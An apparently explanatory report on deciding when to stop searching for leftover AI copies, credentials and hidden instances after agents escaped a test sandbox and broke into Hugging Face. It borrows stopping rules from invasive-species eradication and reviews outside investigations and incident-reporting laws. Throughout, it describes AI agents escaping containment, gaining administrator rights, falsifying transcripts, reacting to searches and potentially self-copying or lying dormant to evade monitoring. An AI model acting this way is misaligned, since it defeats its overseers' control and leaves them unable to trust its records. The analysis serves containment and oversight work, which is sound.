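Returns would fall even if every place were equally easy to search and every target equally easy to find. Suppose a day's search covers a hundredth of an area. With 1,000 targets spread evenly across it, the searchers find about ten a day. With ten targets left, they find about one every ten days, so each find takes 100 times as much searching.

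Under these conditions, halving the number of targets takes the same effort every time. Getting from 79,000 goats to 1,000 takes a little over six halvings, and getting from 1,000 to one takes about ten. If each halving had cost the same on Santiago, the last thousand goats would have taken about 60 per cent of the money instead of a third. This estimate ignores births and price changes, but it suggests that better methods at the end saved the team a lot of money.

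The remaining targets also tend to be the ones the method is worst at finding. Suppose 1,000 targets remain, 900 of them easy to find and 100 hard, and each sweep finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones.

| Sweep | Found | Still there | Hard ones as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | 270 | 33% |
| 2 | 153 | 117 | 69% |
| 3 | 37 | 80 | 91% |
| 4 | 13 | 67 | 98% |
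| 5 | 8 | 59 | 99.5% |

After three sweeps, 80 targets remain. The number found has fallen by about three quarters each time, and extending that trend would predict only about a dozen more finds in total. The number has fallen mainly because the sweeps have already found most of the targets they are good at finding.

Living targets can also learn to avoid hunters. *Feral Goats on Raoul Island*, a study of a long campaign in New Zealand's Kermadec Islands, found that on average 19 per cent of goats escaped each encounter with hunters. Campbell and colleagues trained their hunters partly to stop goats escaping and becoming wary, and none of the goats they targeted in 1999 got away. Unlike a forgotten checkpoint, a running agent can react to a search, as agents on the German wiki did, so an operator has good reason to prepare its sweeps quietly.

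### When survivors multiply

The last find can be worth more than all the earlier ones if the surviving items can multiply. When the last item is inactive, finding it may be worth little, because the search takes so much effort and removes only one item.

Suppose an operator removes 99 of 100 copies of an AI system, and the number of remaining copies doubles every month. After seven months there are 128 copies, more than at the start. If the operator had removed only 90, the remaining ten would have passed 100 in four months. Removing nine more copies therefore delayed the return to the original number by three months.

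More generally, *s* survivors take log₂(*N*/*s*) doubling times to return to the original number *N*. Removing 50 of 100 copies therefore delays regrowth by one month, as does removing one of the last two, while removing the final copy prevents regrowth altogether.

The doubling assumes that every copy succeeds in replicating, but a lone survivor might disappear by luck, for instance if somebody wipes its machine. If each copy has a one-in-five chance every month of being lost before it can double, the descendants of a single survivor eventually die out about a quarter of the time, which is too rarely for an operator to count on.

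Goats provide a real example of regrowth. Daly (1989), in *Eradication of feral goats from small islands*, notes that before hunting began, the goat population on the island of Pinta grew from three to over 20,000 in 12 years, which means it doubled about every 11 months. Thinning a population can also help the survivors. On San Clemente Island, goats were still present 17 years after the US Navy began an intensive eradication programme. Keegan (1994), in *Ecology of Feral Goats Eradicated on San Clemente Island, California*, found that these goats had more young and survived better than goats elsewhere, presumably because there were so few of them.

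Searchers can shrink a growing population of copies only by removing them faster than new ones appear. If copies double every month and a monthly sweep finds and removes a share *d* of them, the number is multiplied each month by 2(1 − *d*), so it falls only if *d* is above 50 per cent. At 80 per cent, 100 copies drop below one on average within six months, but at 40 per cent they increase by a fifth every month.

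The number of copies found can fall from sweep to sweep even while the number remaining grows. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 900 easy and 100 hard leftovers, each survivor makes one copy of itself between sweeps, and the copy is as hard to find as the original. The first four sweeps find 730, 306, 148 and 104, which looks like steady progress. But the number remaining goes from 270 after the first sweep to 536 after the fourth, and almost all of those 536 are hard to find. The number found doesn't start to rise until the fifth sweep.

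How much of this applies to an AI incident depends on what is left. A forgotten checkpoint or an unused password doesn't multiply, so finding it prevents only the harm that one item could do. Someone with a signing key can create any number of new credentials. A running agent with access to weights and spare hardware could in principle copy itself, though no one has publicly reported a leading model doing so outside a test. The monthly doubling here is an assumption. At the pace Zhou and Freeman thought possible on cheap devices, say a doubling every three days, one survivor would become 128 in three weeks.

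### No such curve for an AI incident

No AI developer appears to have published a clearance curve, a record of what its searches found plotted against time or effort. OpenAI's dated finds from July 2026 aren't enough to draw one. The hundreds of items from July 20 and the single checkpoint from July 29 are different kinds of residue from different systems, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many hours of searching went into each. Agents were also still creating accounts on July 19, so the total was changing while people were counting. The single find on July 29 could mean that little was left or that few people were looking.

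Anthropic's reviews of its test runs come closer, because the company reported how much it searched each time. But the reviews found past break-ins, not leftovers still in place, and Anthropic changed its search method partway through. One of the four break-ins was found outside any planned sweep.

An operator could produce a usable curve of returns with fairly little effort by keeping records from the first day. For each sweep, it would need to note the systems and dates covered, the hours spent, the number of finds of each kind, and whether each was found by the sweep or by accident. It should also record when each item was created, because otherwise it can't tell a new account from one that earlier sweeps missed.

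## When to stop looking

An operator that keeps such records will see its finds become rarer, and eventually it has to decide what to do next. It can run another active search. It can stop searching but leave low-effort monitoring in place, such as an alarm on every attempt to use a revoked password. Or it can close the incident, send the responders back to their normal jobs and lift the remaining restrictions.

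These options overlap, since monitoring can continue for years after an incident closes. They differ mainly in what they can find. An active search can find a dormant copy, while monitoring can detect a copy only once it does something, and some of the damage may be done by then. If the operator closes the incident and stops monitoring, it will find any remaining copies only by accident.

### A rule for one more sweep

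The operator should sweep again as long as

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that something remains, given the operator's searches so far, and *d* is the chance that the next sweep would find it. *L* is the loss that finding it would avert, and *c* is the cost of the sweep. The product *p* × *d* × *L* is the average saving from one more sweep.

Suppose *p* is 2 per cent, *d* is 50 per cent, a sweep costs $1 million and a find would avert a $500 million loss. The first sweep is worth $5 million on average, well above its cost. If it finds nothing, *p* falls to about 1 per cent (by the formula for empty sweeps given earlier), and a second sweep is worth $2.5 million. A third is worth about $1.3 million and a fourth $640,000, which is less than it costs, so the operator stops after three empty sweeps.

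If the loss is 100 times larger, at $50 billion, the operator stops after nine, which makes the search only three times as long.

| Loss that a find would avert | Empty sweeps before stopping | Chance that something still remains |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0 | 2% |
| $500 million | 3 | 0.25% |
| $5 billion | 6 | 0.03% |
| $50 billion | 9 | 0.004% |
| $500 billion | 13 | 0.0002% |

The effort grows with the logarithm of the loss, *L*, because each empty sweep roughly halves the risk. Multiplying *L* by ten adds three or four sweeps. Nobody knows *L* precisely, but an estimate that is off by a factor of ten changes the cost of the search by only $3 million or $4 million.

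The same rule applies to monitoring. Suppose that, after three empty sweeps in the $500 million case, monitoring costs $20,000 a month and has a 5 per cent chance each month of noticing a leftover if one exists. It reduces the expected loss by about $64,000 a month, or $32,000 if a find that late averts only half the loss. Both figures exceed the monthly cost, so monitoring can be worth paying for after active searching no longer is.

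### Where the rule breaks down

If *d* is near zero, the average saving from a sweep is also near zero, however dangerous the leftover may be. In the $500 million example, a sweep with less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a leftover isn't worth running even once, although the average loss at stake is $10 million. The operator would be right to skip that sweep, but that doesn't mean it can safely close the incident.

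Blind spots cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose the loss is $50 billion, and the sweep can't detect a fifth of possible copies and finds the others half the time. The operator still stops after nine empty sweeps, but the chance that a copy remains is 0.41 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent, and the expected loss is about $200 million instead of $2 million. A different kind of search that could find half of the undetectable copies would be worth about $100 million. Before it stops looking, the operator should therefore apply the rule to every kind of search it could run, including those it hasn't tried.

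The rule also fails if *L* has no upper limit. Someone who thinks a surviving copy could end humanity, and who puts an infinite value on preventing that, would never stop searching. No operator can search forever, but an operator could set a budget and ask whether the same money would reduce the danger more if spent on something else, such as better isolation for the next model.

Operators can also easily set *L* too high, because it includes only the loss that finding a copy would avert. Deleting one leftover copy may avert very little if the operator keeps running a model that could escape again by itself, or if the copy is already on a public forum.

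The rule assumes a fixed loss and a single leftover item, so it fits poorly when surviving copies can multiply. Every month of delay then raises the loss, and finding one copy may only postpone the regrowth described earlier. But a growing number of copies also becomes easier to notice, so a year of monitoring that finds nothing is better evidence against multiplying copies than against a forgotten file.

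### When to stop looking for a weed

*Optimal eradication* (Regan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2006) was the first paper to treat when to end an eradication campaign as a question of cost. It calls certainty that an invasive plant has gone "fanciful", since surveyors miss plants and seeds can survive in the soil for years. Managers commonly waited for an arbitrary period, or until the chance that the plant remained fell below 5 or 1 per cent. The paper instead looked for the number of yearly surveys finding no plants that would give the lowest expected cost.

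Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues, in *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, later used the same approach for foxes. In their version, the expected cost of declaring success after *y* years without a find is

(*y* − 1) × *m* + *p* × *f*

where *m* is the yearly cost of the campaign, *p* is the chance that the species is still there, and *f* is the cost of declaring success too soon. The first part rises every year, and the second falls for as long as nobody finds anything. Managers should stop when the total is lowest, which is when another year would add more to the first part than it takes off the second. This is nearly the same test as the rule for one more sweep, with *m* as the cost of the sweep and *f* as the loss.

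Regan and colleagues also estimated persistence, the chance that an undetected population survives from one year to the next. Plants and animals may die out without anyone finding them. A token can also expire without being found, but a file on a disk may not disappear on its own.

Regan and colleagues found that a simple rule of thumb came close to the exact solution, which they calculated with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty. They also applied their model to a campaign against the weed *Helenium amarum* and concluded that the campaign's managers had been cautious in choosing when to stop.

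The fox campaign took place on Phillip Island in Australia, where predation, mainly by foxes, had reduced the little penguins from ten colonies to one. Rout and colleagues estimated that 11 foxes remained in June 2012. The campaign cost AU$160,000 a year, and stopping too soon might mean repeating six years of work, at a cost of AU$960,000. The best time to stop was after three years without detecting a fox, which gave an expected cost of about AU$620,000.

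At that point, there was only a 69 per cent chance that the campaign had succeeded. Getting above 90 per cent would have taken seven years. The four extra years would have cost AU$640,000 and reduced the expected loss from stopping too soon by only about AU$200,000. If a mistake is cheap to repair, a 31 per cent chance of a false clearance can apparently be reasonable. Rout and colleagues also counted an island with one remaining fox as a success, which makes sense for an animal that needs a mate. An AI operator couldn't count a containment effort as successful if one copy of the weights survived.

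When Rout and colleagues raised the cost of a mistake from 6 to 100 times the yearly cost, the best waiting time rose from three years to as much as nine. They regard the original figure of 6 as a minimum because it leaves out lost tourism and harm to wildlife. They also warn that campaigns tend to leave behind the wariest foxes, so a year in which no foxes are found is weaker evidence than it looks. An AI operator would likewise underestimate the cost of a mistake by counting only the repeated clean-up and not the harm to other people.

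Judging by the fox data, operators may also need one method to remove leftover copies and another to confirm that they are gone. Baiting removed the most foxes per hour of work, but spotlighting was the best way to see foxes without removing them. Similarly, rebuilding a machine removes almost everything on it without revealing what was there, so the operator needs a different search to estimate how much may remain elsewhere.

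Later researchers tried to reduce the model's dependence on good estimates of detectability and persistence. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009) uses the dates of past sightings instead. Suppose responders found traces on six separate occasions in the first 20 days and none in the next 20. If something were still there and leaving traces at a constant rate, each of the six finds would have been equally likely to fall in either half of the 40 days, so the chance of all six falling in the first half would be 1 in 64.

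Finds are unlikely to come at a constant rate in a clean-up, because they become rarer as responders remove the easy targets. Rout, Salomon and McCarthy also tried a declining rate, which generally led to a longer wait. Neither version helps with a dormant copy that has never left a trace.

*Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*, by Rout, Thompson and McCarthy (2009), also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates. In practice, this means searching for longer than the best guess suggests. In the $500 million example, if the operator assumes *d* is 50 per cent but it is really 20, the risk after three empty sweeps is about 1 per cent, four times the operator's estimate.

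In *Info-gap theory to determine cost-effective eradication of invasive species*, Liu, Thomas and colleagues (2023) deal with severe uncertainty by asking how wrong the estimates could be before a campaign failed to meet its goal within its budget. An operator with only a rough idea of *d* could ask the same about its sweep plan.

If new invasions keep arriving, surveillance never ends. Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal surveillance and eradication of invasive species in heterogeneous landscapes*, calculated the long-term surveillance effort that would minimise total cost. They found that managers could save a great deal of money by accounting for local differences in sampling costs and the rate of new invasions. Similarly, a company that keeps testing capable models can finish looking for what one incident left behind, but it will need permanent monitoring for new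 incidents. It should probably concentrate that monitoring around its riskiest tests.

### What further searching costs

Searching takes time from people who could be fixing the flaws that let the agents out. It also produces false alarms, which become a larger share of all alarms as the real risk falls. Suppose each sweep in the $500 million example has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm when nothing is there. An alarm during the first sweep has about a one-in-six chance of being real. After three empty sweeps, the chance is one in 40, and responders may be taking alarms less seriously.

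The biggest drawback of a search is probably the work that stops while it runs. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold after that, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Other work continued, including smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

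At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 10,000 chips idle for two weeks costs $6.7 million. This overstates the direct cost if the chips can do other work, but it leaves out the cost of product delays. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause could put OpenAI and its rival Anthropic on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

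If every sweep required a pause like this, each sweep in the earlier examples would cost $7.7 million instead of $1 million. With $500 million at stake, even the first sweep would no longer be worth running. With $50 billion at stake, the operator would stop after seven empty sweeps instead of nine. Operators therefore have good reason to design searches that let ordinary work continue.

OpenAI's pauses also served other purposes, so the search for anything left behind doesn't account for all the time lost. OpenAI says it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Most of this was meant to prevent another escape, although better monitoring could also reveal something left from the last one.

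OpenAI had another reason to slow down, regardless of how well the July clean-up had gone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. This pause was also part of a wider effort, so neither company's experience shows how long a pause a search alone would require.

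### Holding containment until the threat is gone

Gruetzemacher sets a stricter condition for ending containment. His framework covers incidents in which AI systems are outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly. He divides these incidents into accidental ones, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately works against human control.

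For accidental incidents, he proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial incidents, he proposes increasingly severe measures, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and power. Operators or governments would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

After either kind of incident, Gruetzemacher would restart systems in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until complete verification was possible. Leaving containment in place indefinitely or, as he also suggests, replacing the equipment would give near certainty. He expects indefinite containment to be hard to maintain, because a surviving system would probably stay hidden and people would be tempted to reconnect the equipment.

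No finite search can provide complete verification, since an empty sweep lowers *p* but never brings it to zero. Read literally, Gruetzemacher's condition would therefore keep systems contained forever. A more workable version, based on the stopping rule, would be to extend containment by a week if the operator's work in that week would reduce the expected loss by more than the week costs.

Suppose containment costs $5 million a week. In the $50 billion example without a blind spot, the expected loss after nine sweeps is $2 million, so another week wouldn't be worth paying for even if it removed all the risk. With the blind spot, the expected loss is still about $200 million, so another week of containment to try a new kind of search would be well worth the cost. Waiting without searching would achieve little, because a dormant copy would be just as dangerous at the end of the week.

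Gruetzemacher uses a similar comparison to decide when containment should begin. He thinks containment is justified when the damage from an incident is roughly as large as the damage the containment measures would cause. Using the same comparison to decide when containment should end seems consistent with his approach.

His stricter condition makes more sense for a capable adversary. If a system hides until people relax, *d* may be close to zero without the operator knowing, and *L* may have no clear limit. These are two of the conditions under which the stopping rule fails, and an operator facing both might be right to keep systems disconnected or replace them.

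The July break-in doesn't look like that kind of incident. It is closer to an example Gruetzemacher gives of his mildest class, in which an agent spreads malware from a data centre, and its operator ends the instance and then either stops testing the model or tests it more securely. The stopping rule is probably the better guide for such an incident, provided the operator also accounts for what the rule misses.

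### Restoring systems in stages

An operator can also lift containment gradually. It brings back a few systems at a time, starting with the least risky, and watches them before reconnecting more. A sensible order for an AI developer might be:

1. Start the rebuilt machines with no outside connection, and compare them with the approved configuration.
2. Run harmless jobs with an unaffected model, and record any attempt to reach the internet while continuing to block it.
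3. Allow more jobs and a short list of outside addresses.
4. Resume the kind of test that led to the incident, and use the affected model last, if at all.

Reconnecting systems in stages limits what a leftover copy can do if it becomes active as soon as it can. If the copy could cause only a tenth of the full damage during the first stage, and monitoring would catch it then half the time, staging would reduce the expected loss by 45 per cent compared with reconnecting everything at once.

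That benefit depends on someone watching the results. After the first July clean-up, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet just after midnight that night. If OpenAI had first run the tests under restrictions for a few days, with someone reading the server's logs, it would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. If no one had read the logs, those few days would only have delayed it.

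OpenAI was more careful after the second clean-up. It decided separately for each workload whether models could run again, and set conditions on the environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review. It has not said how long it watched each workload before allowing more.

Each stage should last long enough for the expected kinds of leftover to become active. A scheduled job that runs once a month might not run at all during a two-week stage. A hostile system that understood the plan could wait for the final stage, so the operator should keep some monitoring in place after that stage ends.

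### Closing an incident and reopening it

NIST's current guidance, by Nelson and colleagues, calls for an organisation to use criteria when it declares recovery over, but leaves the choice of criteria largely to the organisation. For an AI incident, reasonable ones would be:

- For each kind of residue, the operator has run at least one search that can find it, and has tested how well that search works.
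- No other search the operator could run would save more on average than it costs.
- The operator has replaced every exposed key and confirmed that the old ones no longer work.
- Someone has explained every discrepancy in the records, or at least written down those that nobody can explain.
- A named person is responsible for the remaining monitoring, with a date for reviewing it.

The operator should agree on these stopping conditions before the first sweep, when there is less pressure to get back to work. Going by its public account, OpenAI could not have met the third condition in August, because it had only begun rekeying the affected checkpoints.

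Conservation managers often use a fixed waiting period instead, typically two years without a detection for animals and three to five for weeds. A fixed period is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how thorough the search was or how much harm a mistake would do. It may still help operators decide how long to keep monitoring. For example, if agents have obtained tokens valid for a year and the operator can't be sure that all of them have been revoked, the operator should monitor for at least that year.

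An operator also needs to decide in advance what would make it reopen the incident. Good triggers include:

- an attempt to use a revoked credential
- the discovery of a file, account or scheduled job from before the closing date that nobody can account for
- an agent using a password or hiding place that only earlier agents knew
- a report from another organisation that matches the agents' known activity
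- evidence that a search or monitoring tool wasn't working when the operator relied on it

If a tool is found to have been broken, the operator has to recalculate *p* as though the affected sweeps had never happened. The fault is easy to overlook because nothing new has turned up. If two of the three sweeps in the $500 million example prove worthless, *p* rises back to about 1 per cent, and another working sweep is again worth $2.5 million.

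Finding a leftover after closing should also make the operator doubt its earlier searches. Suppose it had run three sweeps of the same quality and thought them equally likely to be good, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding a leftover, or poor, each with a 10 per cent chance. Three good sweeps would miss a leftover 12.5 per cent of the time, and three poor ones would miss it 73 per cent of the time. Finding one afterwards therefore raises the chance that the sweeps were poor from 50 to 85 per cent. The operator should search again with a different method rather than just delete the item and close the incident again. To do this properly, it needs to have kept the logs and disk copies from the original incident.

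## Who must show that nothing remains, and to whom

When an operator closes an incident by its own criteria, outsiders can't inspect its logs or storage to confirm that no copies or hidden instances remain. They have to take its word unless it shows the evidence to someone who can check it. When OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, nobody had settled who should check such evidence or what they should be shown.

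### The dispute over escaped weights

*…but have the weights left the server?* asked OpenAI to show that its AI had not left a copy running on someone else's computer. The blogger wanted developers to do this after every escape, and admitted holding back at first for fear of sounding alarmist. Others had called for openness, but in the blogger's view nobody had made this demand, so the public was treating the incident as over.

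Readers who objected mostly argued that theft of the weights was very unlikely. They said the servers that hold the weights are usually separate from the agents' sandbox, and that reaching them ought to set off more alarms than leaving the sandbox does. Developers also limit how much data can leave their inference servers, and have a strong commercial reason to, since a competitor could use stolen weights. OpenAI had reported nothing that pointed to a theft, so some readers saw no reason to raise the question.

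Supporters of the demand replied that similar assumptions had just failed. Before July, it would have seemed equally reasonable to assume that the sandbox had no route to the internet, or that OpenAI was closely watching a model that had got out before. In August, OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that agents had also gained administrator rights over part of its infrastructure. OpenAI had taken days to notice the agents, so it might have said nothing about the weights only because it hadn't checked.

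The objectors are probably right that the agents are unlikely to have copied the weights. If the chance was one in a thousand, and OpenAI would have noticed and disclosed a theft half the time, its silence lowers the chance to about one in two thousand. That is a small change, but the chance was already small, and the replies give no reason to think it was large.

But a low risk from one incident doesn't justify never checking, because the risk adds up across incidents. California's lawsuit alleges at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving a copy, the chance of at least one copy would be nearly 8 per cent. This overstates the danger, since many of those incidents probably gave agents no route to any weights, but only OpenAI can tell which ones did.

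That seems to be the best argument for putting the burden on the operator. OpenAI has the storage and network logs, and it could describe what it searched in a page or two. Nobody else could do the search. The post talks about one-in-a-million failure rates, but it asks only that developers provide as much evidence as they can to convince independent experts, which an operator can do without proving a negative.

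According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such transcripts might well show an agent planning to copy its weights, but they are weaker evidence that no copy got out, because the July transcripts had gaps and falsified entries.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The closest thing to an outside check so far is the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July. After they questioned how it had put together the data, it invited them back on August 5 and 6. It invited them again on August 15 and 16 to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

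The investigation formally covered June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI says it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to the package server on June 26 and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators could not check whether a model had gained that access earlier, because doing so was outside the investigation's terms.

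They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour, a question OpenAI asked them to add

None of these is about remaining copies or instances. The terms also excluded the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators could have done all the agreed work perfectly without learning whether a copy of the weights existed.

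They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data, but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said the quarantine kept its own researchers from using the model too.

OpenAI copied the message board's files on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the cluster that hosted those files. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages much, but they had no transcripts from July 19 to check this. An investigator looking for remaining copies or hidden instances would have the same difficulty with any log on that cluster.

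OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. The investigators state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked, which is useful because readers at least learn whether the cuts matter.

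### Whether the check was independent

US Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation on September 9. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports his complaints that the investigators couldn't query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted many important details about it. He gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over documents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

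Other critics thought the team was far too small and objected that OpenAI had chosen the period and the questions. Some refused to call the work independent. They argued that OpenAI could have ended the arrangement, stopped supplying free computing credit or invited somebody else next time, and that it still got the good publicity of an outside review.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about this. They took no payment apart from the credit. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their findings and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

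Their findings support them to some extent. They published the evidence of altered transcripts even though it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, and their questions led OpenAI to release a much fuller set. But a check for remaining copies or instances would strain such an arrangement more. If investigators found a stray copy of the weights, the operator would have a strong motive to redact the finding, and might also have a good security reason.

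Some critics want a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American air crashes. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board can demand evidence and writes the findings itself. Senator Chris Van Hollen made a similar but more limited request. He asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI responded to him and the other senator who had questioned it by pointing to its own investigation and report.

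METR had proposed something much broader on July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the proposal would have companies log every incident in which agents misbehave, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones.

| | METR's proposal | What happened at OpenAI |
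|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with small parts missing from most |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the terms |
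| Repairs | Judge whether they address the causes | Outside the terms |

Even METR's full proposal concerns why agents misbehave. It doesn't cover checking whether anything remains, which requires people who can examine disks, keys and network logs.

OpenAI's advisers from CrowdStrike do have those skills. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said their work covered the models' actions inside its own network, at Hugging Face and at other companies. This is closer to a check for leftovers than anything METR did. However, OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire investigators through their lawyers to help keep the findings confidential if someone sues. OpenAI has published its own conclusions but no report by CrowdStrike, so readers can't tell what CrowdStrike examined or whether it disagreed with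 anything.

Inside the company, this work is overseen by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of its foundation's board. OpenAI calls the oversight independent, and the committee could insist on seeing what the search covered, but it still belongs to the organisation whose claims need checking.

### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

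- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk does harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

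The first definition does not cover a theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else, the developer might have to report it only if the way the agent got out met the fourth definition. That seems a serious gap, since the best time to look for a copy is before it does anything.

The report can also be short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the developer to report what remains or how it searched, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk from their models, except reasonable statements made in good faith. So a developer doesn't have to say that nothing is left, but it could be liable if it says so carelessly.

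New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed the escape of model weights as a reportable incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That version required the same kind of brief notice as California's law, but did not require a search for copies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

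Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. The code lists exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, as an example of such a breach. Companies also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the root cause and the company's response.

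The code's security measures also include keeping a register of every device and location where unreleased weights are stored. An accurate register would make it much easier for an operator to look for forgotten checkpoints. But the code doesn't set a test for when an incident counts as resolved, so a company could stop sending updates once it believed nothing remained, without showing how it knew.

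Another difficulty, The Next Web points out, is that the AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says it never released the research model that did most of the work in July. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so OpenAI arguably had to report Sol's part.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on July 23, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. A working switch would have helped OpenAI in July, though not against a copy on someone else's hardware. The bill has no force unless it passes, and Business Standard noted in September that even narrow attempts to regulate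 technology had failed in Congress.

None of these measures requires proof that no copies remain. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory rules on incident reporting and independent assessments. Congress could include a search for remaining copies in either set of rules, for example by requiring developers to list in a final report what they searched and what they could not.

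For now, state authorities are using their ordinary legal powers. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Lawyers can use a subpoena to get storage and traffic logs that a voluntary review might never include, but they have to know to ask for them.

### Certificates of deletion

Regulators have faced a similar problem for years when they order companies to delete data. The best-known failure began with a private request to delete Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected the data in 2014 through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

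After the *Guardian* reported this in December 2015, Facebook told both of them to delete the data and certify that they had, and both provided the certification. Christopher Wylie, a former employee who had also held some of the data, said that Facebook sent him a form to sign and never checked his computer.

In March 2018 the *New York Times* reported that copies of the data still existed and that it had seen some of the raw data. Later that month, Britain's Channel 4 News obtained profiles of 136,000 people in Colorado from someone connected with a campaign that had used Cambridge Analytica's work. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything it got from Kogan. That could have been true of its own servers, but a deletion certificate covers only the data that the signer holds and knows about.

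In March 2018, Facebook sent forensic auditors to Cambridge Analytica's London office, more than two years after asking the company to delete Facebook users' data. The auditors left the same day because the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, wanted to secure the evidence for its own investigation. In October 2018 the Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, partly for doing too little after 2015 to make sure that people holding the data had deleted it.

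The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since ordered several companies to delete both data and the algorithms they built with it. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered any work product that originated even partly from the Facebook data. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Orders against the weight-loss company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023 had similar terms, and Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete what it had shared with them.

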